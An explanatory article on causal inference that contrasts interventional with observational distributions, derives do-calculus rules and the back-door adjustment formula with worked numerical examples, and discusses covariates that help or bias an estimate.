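# Back-door adjustment, the equality of interventional and observational distributions, and the learning of invariant features

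## How does setting a variable differ from observing it?

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with the consequences of actions. Much of statistics describes how variables vary together when nobody interferes, which is their observational distribution. From it we can compute the conditional probability p(y|x), the distribution of an outcome Y among the cases where a variable X happens to have the value x. A doctor choosing a treatment usually wants the interventional distribution, written p(y|do(x)), which is the distribution of Y that would result if somebody forced X to the value x in every case and left every other mechanism alone.

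*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with its opening example, a game with two dice. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y the difference between them. If we observe that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is zero and P(Y=0|X=2) = 1. Now suppose that the scorekeeper writes down 2 as the sum, whatever the dice show. This doesn't change the dice, so the difference is zero with the same probability as for any roll, and P(Y=0|do(X=2)) = 1/6.

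In the dice game, setting X leaves Y with its marginal distribution p(y), the one it has when X is not observed. In other systems, setting X gives Y the same distribution as observing X, p(y|x). Often the result is neither of these, and then a calculation called back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1990s, can sometimes recover the distribution from observational data. Machine-learning researchers have since applied these ideas to prediction. A classifier that relies on a correlation peculiar to its training data fails when conditions change, and they hoped that a classifier built on causal relations would not.

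### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A table of probabilities is not enough to compute an interventional distribution. One also needs a description of how each variable gets its value. A structural causal model supplies this as a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise stands for everything the modeller left out. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a job-training programme. Write C for a person's education and motivation, X for enrolment and Y for later employment:

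C = f(U₁), X = g(C, U₂), Y = h(C, X, U₃)

The functions f, g and h can take any form, but the noise terms U₁, U₂ and U₃ must be independent of one another. A factor that influences two of the variables therefore cannot be part of the noise. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, requires such a factor to be included in the model as a separate variable, even if nobody can measure it.

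The equality sign in a structural equation is a little misleading. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease with severity x and a symptom with severity y, related by y = βx + u. We can rewrite this algebraically as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom produced the disease. A structural equation does not permit that reading because it is an assignment, in which the values on the right determine the value on the left. The geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this problem in the 1920s by drawing arrows next to his equations.

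Those arrows make up the causal graph, which has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause, or parent, to its effect. A variable's descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward. The graph has no cycles, so given the values of the noise terms, the equations determine the variables one at a time, causes before effects. The job-training graph has the arrows C → X, C → Y and X → Y, so C is a parent of both X and Y, and both are its descendants.

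The modeller's assumptions lie mainly in the missing arrows, because an arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be zero. Leaving out an arrow from employment to enrolment rules out any direct influence of employment on enrolment, and leaving out a hidden common cause of the two rules out that source of association.

### Reading independence off the graph

A graph also has consequences for data collected without intervention, which we find with a test called d-separation. A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path can carry an association depends on the shape of its junctions and on which variables we condition on, meaning hold at a known value.

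In an example from Pearl's 1995 paper, farmers fumigate soil (X) to control eelworms (M) and so raise oat yields (Y). If we assume for simplicity that fumigation affects yield only through eelworms, the variables form a chain, X → M → Y. Fumigation then predicts yield, but conditioning on M blocks the path, so fumigation predicts nothing further about yield among plots with the same eelworm population after treatment.

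In a fork, X ← M → Y, X and Y are also associated until we condition on M, although X does not influence Y. For example, last year's eelworm population affects both the farmer's decision to fumigate and the number of eelworms in the soil before treatment this year. The decision and this year's number are therefore associated, and conditioning on last year's population removes the association along this path.

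The collider, X → M ← Y, works in reverse. The path is blocked by default, and conditioning on M opens it. If we toss two fair coins and learn that at least one landed tails, then seeing heads on one means the other must be tails, although neither coin influences the other. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Conditioning on a descendant of M can also open the path, because it carries information about M.

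A set of variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. The set blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. If the set d-separates X from Y, they are independent given the set in every distribution the model can generate, whatever its functions and noise. Suppose we remove the arrow X → Y from the job-training graph, so that the programme has no effect on employment. Enrolment and employment can still be associated through the fork at C, but not among people with the same C.

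Two variables with an open path between them may still be independent, because influences along different paths can cancel exactly. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs.

### Deleting an equation

With a structural model in hand, the definition of an intervention is short. The operation do(x) deletes the equation for X, puts X = x in its place and leaves all the other equations and the distribution of the noise as they were. In the graph, this removes every arrow that points into X. The job-training model becomes

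C = f(U₁), X = x, Y = h(C, x, U₃)

and p(y|do(x)) is by definition the distribution of Y in this altered model. People no longer select themselves into the programme. Somebody assigns them.

All of this assumes that one can change the mechanism behind X without changing the others, an assumption that economists called autonomy. But Wang and colleagues point out that giving a treatment may also change how patients behave or report the outcome. In that case, the function h changes with the intervention, and the altered model gives the wrong answer.

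If autonomy does hold, we can derive the interventional distribution from the observational one in a few steps. List the variables V₁, …, Vₙ with causes before effects. Probability theory alone lets us write their joint distribution as a product in which each variable appears conditional on all the earlier ones. But once the parents of Vᵢ have their values, Vᵢ varies only with its own noise, and that noise is independent of everything earlier in the list. The earlier variables that are not parents therefore drop out:

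p(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(vᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. Each factor is simply the probability that the equation for Vᵢ, fed with those parent values and a random draw of its noise, yields vᵢ. Now apply do(x). The other variables keep their equations and their noise, so they keep their factors. The factor for X, p(x | parents of X), gives way to certainty that X equals x. What remains is the truncated factorisation:

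p(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ p(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable except X

for all combinations of values in which X equals x, and zero for the rest. For job training the observational product is p(c) p(x|c) p(y|x,c), and the truncated one is p(c) p(y|x,c). (Summed over c, the latter is the simplest case of back-door adjustment.)

To condition on X = x, we take the joint probability of each combination of values with X = x and divide it by p(x), which is the same for every combination. To set X = x, we instead divide by p(x | parents of X), which depends on the values of those parents. When we condition, the value of X is evidence about its causes, because the usual mechanism produced it. After an intervention, the value comes from outside that mechanism, so it is not evidence about those causes.

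The difference can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model of a drug in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and physicians mostly give the drug to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and kills everyone else. In the observational distribution, about 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of the untreated, so the drug looks effective. But if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official gave it to no one. Treated patients do well in the observational data because patients who receive the drug are more likely to be resistant. If everyone were treated, receiving the drug would no longer indicate resistance, and still only a quarter of patients would be resistant.

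The idea of representing an action by changing an equation came from economics. Heckman and Pinto (2015), in *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo*, call Trygve Haavelmo's papers of 1943 and 1944 the first rigorous treatment of causality, and Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits him with first recognising that economic models could guide policy. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, explicitly deleted the equation and introduced the phrase "wiping out" for doing so. James Robins published the truncated factorisation in 1986 as the g-formula. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines arrived at it independently and called it the manipulation theorem. Pearl connected deleting equations to deleting arrows, and he has credited a slide that Spirtes showed at a congress in Uppsala in 1991 with giving him the key idea.

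### One joint distribution, three graphs

The derivation started from a known graph. Without one, the same data can support quite different answers, as an example with two binary variables shows. Suppose that P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.2. Then X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.4 and both 0 with probability 0.4, and each mixed combination has probability 0.1, so P(Y=1) = 0.5. The following three models all produce exactly these numbers.

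| Graph | How the variables get their values | P(Y=1) after do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X is a fair coin; Y copies X, but flips with probability 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Y → X | Y is a fair coin; X copies Y, but flips with probability 0.2 | 0.5 |
| X ← H → Y | H is a hidden fair coin; X copies H; Y copies H, but flips with probability 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last column follows from the truncated factorisation, because the factor for X is different in each graph. If X causes Y, the joint distribution is p(x) p(y|x), and deleting p(x) leaves p(y|x), which gives 0.8. If Y causes X, the same distribution factorises as p(y) p(x|y), and deleting p(x|y) leaves p(y), which gives 0.5. With the hidden cause, the product is p(h) p(x|h) p(y|h). Deleting p(x|h) and summing over h leaves p(y), which again gives 0.5.

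Even with infinitely many observations of X and Y, an investigator would know the four joint probabilities exactly but still not know whether forcing X to 1 raises the chance of Y from 0.5 to 0.8 or does nothing. Pearl's 1995 paper uses this pattern to prove that the data cannot determine an effect under given assumptions. Such a proof needs only two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same distribution of the observed variables but different effects.

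Measuring more variables sometimes helps determine the effect of an intervention, but Bareinboim and colleagues give a case with three variables where it does not. In both the chain X → M → Y and its reversal, X ← M ← Y, the starting variable is a fair coin and each later variable copies the one before it, with a 0.1 probability of flipping the value. The two joint distributions are identical, and the only independence either graph implies is between X and Y given M. Yet P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in its reversal.

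Two variables can also be uncorrelated even though one affects the other. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a model in which treatment and recovery are independent in the observational data, although treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. They also prove that for every structural causal model there is another with the same observational distribution and different interventional ones. For any system with some dependence in it, one can build such a model by letting a single unobserved variable generate all the observed ones, as the hidden coin does in the table, so that no observed variable has any effect on another.

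Trained networks can show the same gap. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 examples of three coloured digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers disagreed with the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as hue-based labels would have. The task is artificial and deliberately ambiguous, but held-out accuracy could not have exposed the problem because the held-out images followed the same rule as the training images.

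Data from a single setting therefore cannot determine p(y|do(x)) without causal assumptions. Pearl states the general principle that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. The assumption may be modest. For example, if X comes before Y in time, we can rule out the graph Y → X, though not the graph with the hidden cause. We can sometimes also distinguish two graphs by assuming a form for the equations, but that assumption too comes from outside the data.

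The alternative is to collect data under a second setting, such as a randomised experiment, in which the investigator sets X by a coin toss unconnected to anything else and estimates p(y|do(x)) directly from the results. In the example, a result of 0.8 would rule out every graph but X → Y. A result of 0.5 would rule out only X → Y, and the investigator would need a second experiment, this time setting Y, to distinguish the other two graphs. Forcing Y to 1 makes P(X=1) equal to 0.8 if Y causes X, and leaves it at 0.5 if a hidden coin drives both.

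### Environments

Few data sets come from deliberate experiments, but many come from more than one set of conditions. Environments are conditions, such as different hospitals or successive years, under which people measure the same variables but some mechanisms may differ. In a structural model, each environment has its own copy of the equations, some of which may be the same in every copy, and a variable E records which environment a case came from. The intervention do(x) is an extreme environment that changes only the equation for X and fixes X at x. A milder change might make X = 1 more common without fixing X. Because the equations are autonomous, if two environments differ only in the equation for X, every other variable keeps the same distribution given its parents. In the example with X → Y, a new environment could raise P(X=1) from 0.5 to 0.9, and P(Y=1|X=1) would still be 0.8.

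## When does setting X give p(y|x), and when does it give p(y)?

We can often use a causal graph to tell what an intervention will do before we know any of the probabilities, by looking at two kinds of path. A directed path from X to Y follows every arrow forward and carries the influence of X on Y. A back-door path from X to Y begins with an arrow into X, as X ← C → Y does in the job-training graph, and any association along it comes from something other than X's influence on Y.

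If we condition on nothing, only directed paths from X to Y and back-door paths can carry an association. Any other path starts with an arrow out of X but reverses direction before reaching Y. At the first reversal, two arrows point into the same variable, so that variable is a collider and blocks the path. Colliders block back-door paths too, so a back-door path is open only if X and Y share a common cause along it, X ← … ← H → … → Y, or Y causes X along it, X ← … ← Y.

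The two conditions are then short:

- If no back-door path between X and Y is open, p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x).
- If no directed path runs from X to Y, p(y|do(x)) = p(y).

Both follow from the truncated factorisation.

### Why setting can equal observing

The truncated factorisation is the observational joint distribution without the factor for X. Write pa for the values of X's parents. For every combination of values in which X equals x,

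p(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = p(v₁, …, vₙ) / p(x|pa)

as long as the denominator is never zero. Suppose that Y is not itself a parent of X (if it were, Y → X would be an open back-door path). We sum both sides over every variable except X, its parents and Y. The numerator becomes p(y, x, pa), which equals p(y|x,pa) p(x|pa) p(pa), and the middle factor cancels against the denominator. Summing over the parents as well leaves

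p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|x,pa) p(pa)

which appears in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) as the adjustment formula for parents. Ordinary conditioning gives nearly the same sum:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,pa) p(pa|x)

The two sums differ only in their weights, because observing X changes the probabilities of its parents and setting X does not. But if Y is independent of those parents given X, then p(y|x,pa) equals p(y|x) for all values of the parents, so both sums equal p(y|x) whatever the weights.

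We still have to show that this independence holds whenever no back-door path is open. Suppose the graph did not imply it. Then some parent P of X would have a path to Y that is open given X. If that path has no collider, we can put the arrow X ← P in front of it and obtain an open back-door path. If it has colliders, conditioning on X opens them only if each is X or an ancestor of X. We can then trace the arrows back from X to the collider nearest Y and follow the rest of the path to Y. This is also an open back-door path, so a graph without one must imply the independence. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, which first appeared in 1994, Pearl (2013) uses the independence itself as the condition, requiring X to d-separate its parents from Y.

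### Why setting can change nothing

For the other condition, we start again from the product of all the factors except the one for X, and sum out the descendants of X, latest first. The latest descendant is not a parent of any remaining variable, so it occurs only in its own factor. That factor is a conditional probability, which sums to one over the values of its variable, so it disappears. We repeat this until no descendants are left.

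The factors that remain belong to variables that X does not influence. None of these variables has X or a descendant of X as a parent, so the value x no longer appears in the formula. Summing the descendants of X and then X itself out of the observational distribution gives the same product, so the intervention does not change the joint distribution of the variables that X does not influence. If no directed path runs from X to Y, then Y is one of them, and setting X gives p(y).

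This argument holds even if X and Y have strong hidden common causes. In Pearl's example, a low barometer reading is good evidence of a storm because air pressure affects both, but somebody who forces the needle down learns nothing about the weather.

### Rules 2 and 3 of the do-calculus

The two conditions are special cases of rules that Pearl published in his 1995 paper as part of the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain a do. The general versions allow us to observe some covariates C as well:

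- Rule 2: p(y|do(x),c) = p(y|x,c) if C d-separates X from Y in the graph without the arrows that leave X.
- Rule 3: p(y|do(x),c) = p(y|c) if C d-separates X from Y in the graph without the arrows that enter X, provided that C contains no descendant of X.

Without the arrows that leave X, only back-door paths remain. Without the arrows that enter it, only the paths that start forward remain. If C is empty, we recover the two conditions above. (Rule 1 states that d-separation is still a valid test of independence after an intervention. All three rules also hold if somebody keeps further variables fixed throughout.)

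The proviso in rule 3 deals with cases such as Y → X → S, where a disease causes a fever and the fever causes a high thermometer reading. Deleting the arrow from disease to fever disconnects the disease from the rest of the graph, so the d-separation holds. Yet p(y|do(x),s) equals the marginal p(y) while p(y|s) does not, because a high reading is evidence of disease only when nobody has set the patient's temperature. Pearl's full rule allows C to contain descendants of X, but then keeps the arrows into X when testing for d-separation.

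We can also derive both rules by adding a switch F to the graph, with a single arrow F → X. When F is idle, X follows its usual equation, and in each of its other positions F forces X to a particular value. Intervening on X is then the same as observing F in one of those positions, so we can use ordinary d-separation. Rule 2 applies if Y is independent of F given X. An open back-door path violates this condition, because X is a collider between F and X's other parents, and conditioning on X connects them. Rule 3 applies if Y is independent of F when we don't condition on X, and a directed path from X to Y violates that condition. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) states the rules in terms of such switches and proves them for systems with feedback loops, using a modified form of d-separation.

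Pearl's three rules are enough to derive every interventional distribution that a graph and observational data determine, though Pearl did not know this in 1995. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) credits the proof to two 2006 papers, one by Shpitser and Pearl and the other by Huang and Valtorta. So if no sequence of steps removes every do from an expression, the graph and the observational distribution do not determine its value.

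### The four cases

A graph can have a directed path from X to Y or lack one, and can have an open back-door path or lack one.

| Directed path from X to Y | Open back-door path | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | p(y\|do(x)) = p(y\|x) = p(y) | Two unconnected coins |
| Yes | No | p(y\|do(x)) = p(y\|x) | X → Y |
| No | Yes | p(y\|do(x)) = p(y) | Y → X, or X ← H → Y |
| Yes | Yes | Neither equality is guaranteed | Job training |

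If no open path of either kind connects X and Y, they are independent and all three distributions are equal. The dice game belongs in the third row because the two dice determine both the sum and the difference.

In the last row, the interventional probability need not lie between p(y) and p(y|x). In the earlier drug example, the survival rate if everyone took the drug would be lower than the observed rate among either the treated or the untreated, and so lower than the observed rate in the whole population. Even when p(y|x) and p(y) are equal, the interventional probability can differ from both, because a treatment can be uncorrelated with recovery and still affect it.

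An investigator doesn't always need the whole graph to know which case applies. Zhang (2008), in *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, compares the graphs X → Y → Z and X ← Y → Z, which observational data cannot distinguish. Setting X gives p(y|x) in the first graph and p(y) in the second. But p(z|do(y)) = p(z|y) in both graphs, because Y has a directed path to Z and no open back-door path.

### Randomised treatments

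In a randomised experiment, no variable in the system influences X. The graph therefore has no arrows into X and no back-door paths, so p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x). Pearl points out that any graph without back-door paths between X and Y represents a design free of confounding, whether or not X is randomised.

The equality holds only for the variable that the investigator randomised. Many clinical trials randomise which treatment each patient is offered, but some patients do not take it. Write R for the offer and X for the treatment taken. Nothing influences R, so p(y|do(r)) = p(y|r), and the trial correctly measures the effect of offering the treatment. But unmeasured factors, such as how ill the patients feel, may influence both whether they take the treatment and whether they recover. These factors open a back-door path between X and Y, which puts the effect of X in the last row of the table. Pearl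 notes that the data then give upper and lower bounds on p(y|do(x)), which sometimes coincide, but in general one cannot compute the exact value without further assumptions.

### Setting all the parents of Y

We can also set several variables at once, in which case the truncated factorisation omits the factor for each of them. Suppose we set every parent of Y, and write pa(y) for their values. Then

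p(y|do(pa(y))) = p(y|pa(y))

To prove this, we sum out the descendants of Y as before. The intervention has fixed Y's parents, so Y's factor, p(y|pa(y)), doesn't depend on the other variables and we can take it outside the sum. The remaining factors sum to one.

The equality holds however the parents are related, even if hidden variables influence several of them. In the job-training model, education C affects both enrolment X and employment Y, so setting X alone does not give p(y|x). But C and X are the only parents of Y, so p(y|do(c,x)) = p(y|c,x). The back-door path X ← C → Y is still in the graph, but fixing C blocks it.

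However, the set must include all of Y's parents, even those nobody has measured, which is a demanding requirement. If a hidden variable H directly influences both X and Y, it is a parent of Y, and setting only the measured parents may not give the conditional distribution. The proof requires Y's noise to be independent of all the variables we set, but an omitted parent that also influences X would become part of that noise and break the independence.

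### Anticausal prediction

Many prediction problems involve inferring a cause from its effect, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. If Y causes X in a graph without cycles, no directed path leads from X back to Y, so p(y|do(x)) = p(y). For example, suppressing a fever does not cure the infection that caused it.

Here Y → X is itself an open back-door path. It has no variable in the middle, so conditioning on a covariate cannot block it. Maathuis and Colombo (2015), in *A Generalized Back-Door Criterion*, observe that the parents of X are always a suitable set to adjust for, unless Y is one of them. In that case no suitable set exists, but rule 3 still gives the effect of X on Y without any adjustment.

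If all the features are effects of the label, p(y|do(x)) is the same for every x, and a classifier that used it would always report the base rate. Someone diagnosing a patient wants p(y|x). The interventional distribution gives the probability of disease if somebody changed the symptoms, which is seldom what the diagnostician wants to know.

Often the features include both causes and effects of the label. Suppose that exposure to a toxin (X₁) causes a disease (Y), which causes a symptom (X₂), so that the graph is X₁ → Y → X₂. Half of all people are exposed. The disease copies the exposure, except that it flips with probability 0.2, and the symptom copies the disease, except that it flips with probability 0.1. Among exposed people without the symptom, the probability of disease is

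0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

Suppose we now expose somebody and suppress the symptom. X₂ has no directed path to Y, so rule 3 lets us drop do(x₂). X₁ has no back-door path to Y, so rule 2 lets us replace do(x₁) with x₁. This gives p(y|x₁), which is 0.8. Setting all the features therefore gives a prediction based on the causes alone. Among people nobody has interfered with, that prediction is less accurate than the one that also uses the symptom.

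Rule 3 also doesn't guarantee that p(y) is the same in every environment, because something other than setting X may change it. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (2020) includes an anticausal example in which the noise terms of both features and of the label shift by +1 in the training environment and by −1 in the target environment. Setting the features would not change the label's marginal distribution in either environment, but that distribution differs between the two.

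### Selecting on a collider

So far the data have come from the whole population. If the sample includes only some cases, an equality that the graph guarantees for the population can fail in the sample. Zhang describes selection bias as occurring when a unit's probability of being sampled depends on some of its properties, and singles out the case where two or more properties of interest affect that probability. Selection is then a collider between those properties, and every analysis of the sample conditions on it.

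Suppose a randomised trial tests a drug that has no effect. Half the patients recover whether or not they take it, so p(y|do(x)), p(y|x) and p(y) are all 1/2. Half of the treated patients who fail to recover drop out, and everyone else completes the trial. Of every 100 treated patients, 50 recover and stay, 25 fail to recover and stay, and 25 leave. If the researchers analyse only those who stayed, the recovery rate is two thirds among treated patients and half among untreated patients, so the drug looks effective. If the two groups started with equal numbers, the overall recovery rate among those who stayed is 57%, so the researchers' estimate of p(y) is also wrong.

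Randomisation did not prevent this because the path X → S ← Y, where S records whether the patient stayed in the trial, starts with an arrow out of X and so is not a back-door path. Rule 2 still holds within the sample, so p(y|do(x),s) = p(y|x,s), and if everyone took the drug, two thirds of those who completed the trial would recover. But the drug affects who completes the trial, and we wanted p(y|do(x)), the probability for all patients.

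Selection can also open a back-door path. Suppose X copies one hidden fair coin, Y copies another, and we keep a record only if the coins match. The path between X and Y passes through both coins, with a collider at the variable for whether the record is kept. In the full data X and Y are independent. In the records we keep, X always equals Y, so p(Y=1|X=1) is 1, although forcing X to 1 would leave p(Y=1) at 1/2 even among the cases we keep. Here rule 2 itself fails within the sample. Randomising X would have prevented this by cutting X off from its coin, whereas the trial with dropouts was already randomised.

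Most graphical results leave out selection into the sample. Zhang sets it aside explicitly, and Maathuis and Colombo allow any number of hidden variables but none that determines whether a unit is in the sample. Even in their setting, conditioning on a collider can be unavoidable, because a variable may be a collider on one path and the middle of a chain or fork on another. They give an example in which every way of blocking one back-door path opens a second, and the only measured variables that could block the second are descendants of X.

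### What the graph guarantees

The two conditions are sufficient. If the graph satisfies one of them, the corresponding equality holds whatever the functions and the noise may be. A particular distribution can satisfy an equality without them. In the job-training model, the observational and interventional probabilities differ by

p(y|x) − p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|x,c) [p(c|x) − p(c)]

where the sum runs over the values of C. If C has only two values, high and low education, this reduces to a product:

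[p(y|x,high) − p(y|x,low)] × [p(high|x) − p(high)]

The product is zero if education makes no difference to employment among people with X = x, or if seeing X = x is no evidence about education. Either can be true even though the graph has arrows from C to both variables. With three or more values of C, non-zero terms can also cancel by accident.

If a graph fails a condition, however, some distribution on that graph violates the corresponding equality. If there is a directed path from X to Y, let X be a fair coin and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, with every other arrow switched off. Setting X then determines Y, although each value of Y has marginal probability 1/2. If there is an open back-door path, let its source be a fair coin and let the variables along the arrows to X and to Y copy its value, again with every other arrow switched off. Observing X then reveals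 Y, but setting X leaves the probability of each value of Y at 1/2.

Zhang reports that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines called their version of the conditions "almost necessary" for this reason. Maathuis and Colombo make the statement exact by requiring equality in every distribution that fits the graph, for which the graphical conditions are both necessary and sufficient. Pearl's 1994 paper calls its condition for p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x) sufficient in the text, but uses "iff" in the formula beneath it.

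If the equality of p(y|do(x)) and p(y|x) follows from the graph, it still holds after any change to the functions or the noise, as long as the change adds no arrows. If the equality depends on terms that happen to cancel, a shift in the distribution of education alone could break it.

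## What does back-door adjustment do when neither equality holds?

Neither equality is guaranteed in the job-training model, where education affects both enrolment and employment. Back-door adjustment deals with this case by comparing people who have the same education and then averaging over the levels of education. Pearl's 1995 paper gives a test for the covariates that make this work. A set of variables C satisfies the back-door criterion if

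- C contains no descendant of X, and
- C blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

If C passes the test, the adjustment formula gives the interventional distribution:

p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|x,c) p(c)

where the sum runs over the values of C. The earlier formula for the parents of X is a special case. But investigators often can't measure all the parents, and the criterion lets them use other variables instead.

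### Why the formula works

Probability theory alone lets us split the interventional distribution by the values of C:

p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|do(x),c) p(c|do(x))

Two steps then remove the do from the right-hand side. No directed path leads from X to any member of C, so setting X does not change the distribution of C, and p(c|do(x)) = p(c) by rule 3.

The central step is to show that p(y|do(x),c) = p(y|x,c), which means that setting X and observing X give the same distribution of Y within each stratum of C (the cases that share the value c). Rule 2 allows this exchange because C blocks every back-door path. (Deleting the arrows out of X, as the rule requires, cannot unblock a path, because it can remove a collider's descendants but cannot add any.) Substituting both results gives the adjustment formula.

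Maathuis and Colombo start from these two equalities, which they call the invariance criterion because under each, an intervention on X leaves some distribution unchanged. Adjusting for any set C that satisfies both gives the correct answer, by the same two substitutions.

As with the parents of X, ordinary conditioning differs from back-door adjustment only in its weights, using p(c|x) instead of p(c). The weights p(c|x) describe only the people who happened to have X = x, but the intervention would set X = x for the whole population, which p(c) describes.

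### A worked example

Suppose that half of all people have a high level of education (C = 1). Of these, 80% enrol in the programme, compared with 20% of the others. The probability of employment is

P(Y=1|x,c) = 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.4c

so the programme adds 30 percentage points at either level of education. Among 1,000 people we would expect these numbers:

| Education | Enrolled | Of these, employed | Not enrolled | Of these, employed |
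|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 320 | 100 | 50 |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 400 | 40 |

Of the 500 people who enrolled, 360 have jobs, so P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.72. Of the whole population of 1,000, 450 have jobs, so P(Y=1) = 0.45. If everyone were enrolled, 80% of the 500 people with high education and 40% of the 500 with low education would have jobs, for a total of 600, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.60.

Both calculations use the same employment rates within the strata, 0.8 and 0.4. Conditioning on enrolment weights them by 0.8 and 0.2, because 400 of the 500 people who enrolled have high education. Adjustment weights each by 0.5.

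The same calculation for people who did not enrol gives P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.18 and P(Y=1|do(X=0)) = 0.30. Directly comparing the two groups would therefore give an effect of 54 percentage points, when the programme's true effect is 30.

### When the formula reduces to p(y|x) or p(y)

We can now recover the two equalities from the adjustment formula. If C is independent of X, then p(c|x) = p(c), so adjusting and conditioning use the same weights. If Y is independent of C given X, the weights make no difference, as we saw for the parents of X. In either case the formula gives p(y|x).

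If Y is independent of X given C, then p(y|x,c) = p(y|c), and the formula becomes Σ p(y|c) p(c), which is p(y). Changing one feature of the example at a time confirms all three results:

| Model | P(Y=1\|X=1) | Adjusted value | P(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Half of each education group enrols | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Education has no direct effect: P(Y=1\|x,c) = 0.3 + 0.3x | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
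| The programme has no effect: P(Y=1\|x,c) = 0.1 + 0.4c | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the last row people who enrolled still do better than average, 0.42 against 0.30, but only because more of them have high education.

These reductions use only algebra, so they hold for any variable substituted for C, including one that fails the back-door criterion. The formula always returns a number, but whether that number equals p(y|do(x)) depends on the graph.

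### Covariates that help

A useful covariate need not be a common cause of X and Y. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) work out what adjusting for one variable does in each of eighteen small graphs. If a hidden variable U affects enrolment (X) only through education (C), as in X ← C ← U → Y, then adjusting for C blocks the path even though C does not affect Y except through X. Adjusting for C would also block the path if C lay between U and Y instead. A common cause of X and a mediator (a variable on a directed path from X to Y) also confounds the effect of X, so we need to block that path too.

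Adjusting for other covariates does not change the answer, but it does change the precision. Adjusting for a variable that affects only Y usually makes the estimate more precise, because the variable accounts for some of the variation in Y. Adjusting for a variable that affects only X usually makes the estimate less precise, because it leaves less variation in X from which to estimate the effect.

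### Covariates that do harm

Adjusting for a mediator blocks the part of the effect that passes through it. In the earlier chain of coins, X → M → Y, with a 0.1 probability of flipping at each step, setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 0.82. But Y is independent of X given M, so if we adjust for M, the formula reduces to the marginal probability of Y = 1, which is 0.5, and the effect disappears. An investigator who wants only the direct effect of X, the part that does not pass through M, may have a reason to hold M constant, but a hidden common cause of M and Y would still bias the result.

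Adjusting for a descendant of a mediator causes a similar bias. Suppose A copies M, again with a 0.1 probability of flipping. Adjusting for A gives about 0.70 instead of 0.82, because A is a noisy record of M. In *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*, Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016) explain this with routes that may visit a variable twice. One such route runs from X through M to A, then back to M and on to Y. Both arrows on this route at A point into A, so A is a collider, and conditioning on it opens a route that does not follow the arrows forward all the way from X to Y.

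Adjusting for an effect of the outcome is harmful for much the same reason. Cinelli and colleagues give an example from economic history. Records suggest that men in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States became shorter while childhood nutrition improved. Some of the records describe soldiers, and taller men may have had better opportunities outside the army. If so, height affected who enlisted, and anyone who studies only soldiers conditions on an effect of height. Adjusting for an effect of Y does, however, still allow a valid test of whether X has any effect on Y, because if X has none, the two remain independent after the adjustment.

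A variable can also be a collider between the treatment and some other cause of the outcome. Babies of mothers who smoke have a higher risk of dying than other babies, but the relationship reverses among babies with low birth weight. Cinelli and colleagues suggest that this may be collider bias. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do birth defects and malnutrition, which also raise mortality. If a non-smoker's baby has a low birth weight, something other than smoking must have caused it, and that cause may be more dangerous. The reversal would then not be evidence that smoking protects small babies.

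### M-bias

All of these harmful variables come after the treatment, but adjusting for a variable measured earlier can also be harmful. An example is C in the graph X ← U₁ → C ← U₂ → Y, which looks like the letter M if we draw the two hidden causes, U₁ and U₂, at the top. Because C is a collider, the back-door path is blocked until we adjust for C.

Such a covariate can arise naturally. Suppose we want to know whether one person's civic engagement influences another's a year later, and C records whether the two are friends. Each person's altruism affects their own engagement and whether the two become friends. If we look only at pairs of friends, we may find an association between their engagement levels even if neither person influences the other.

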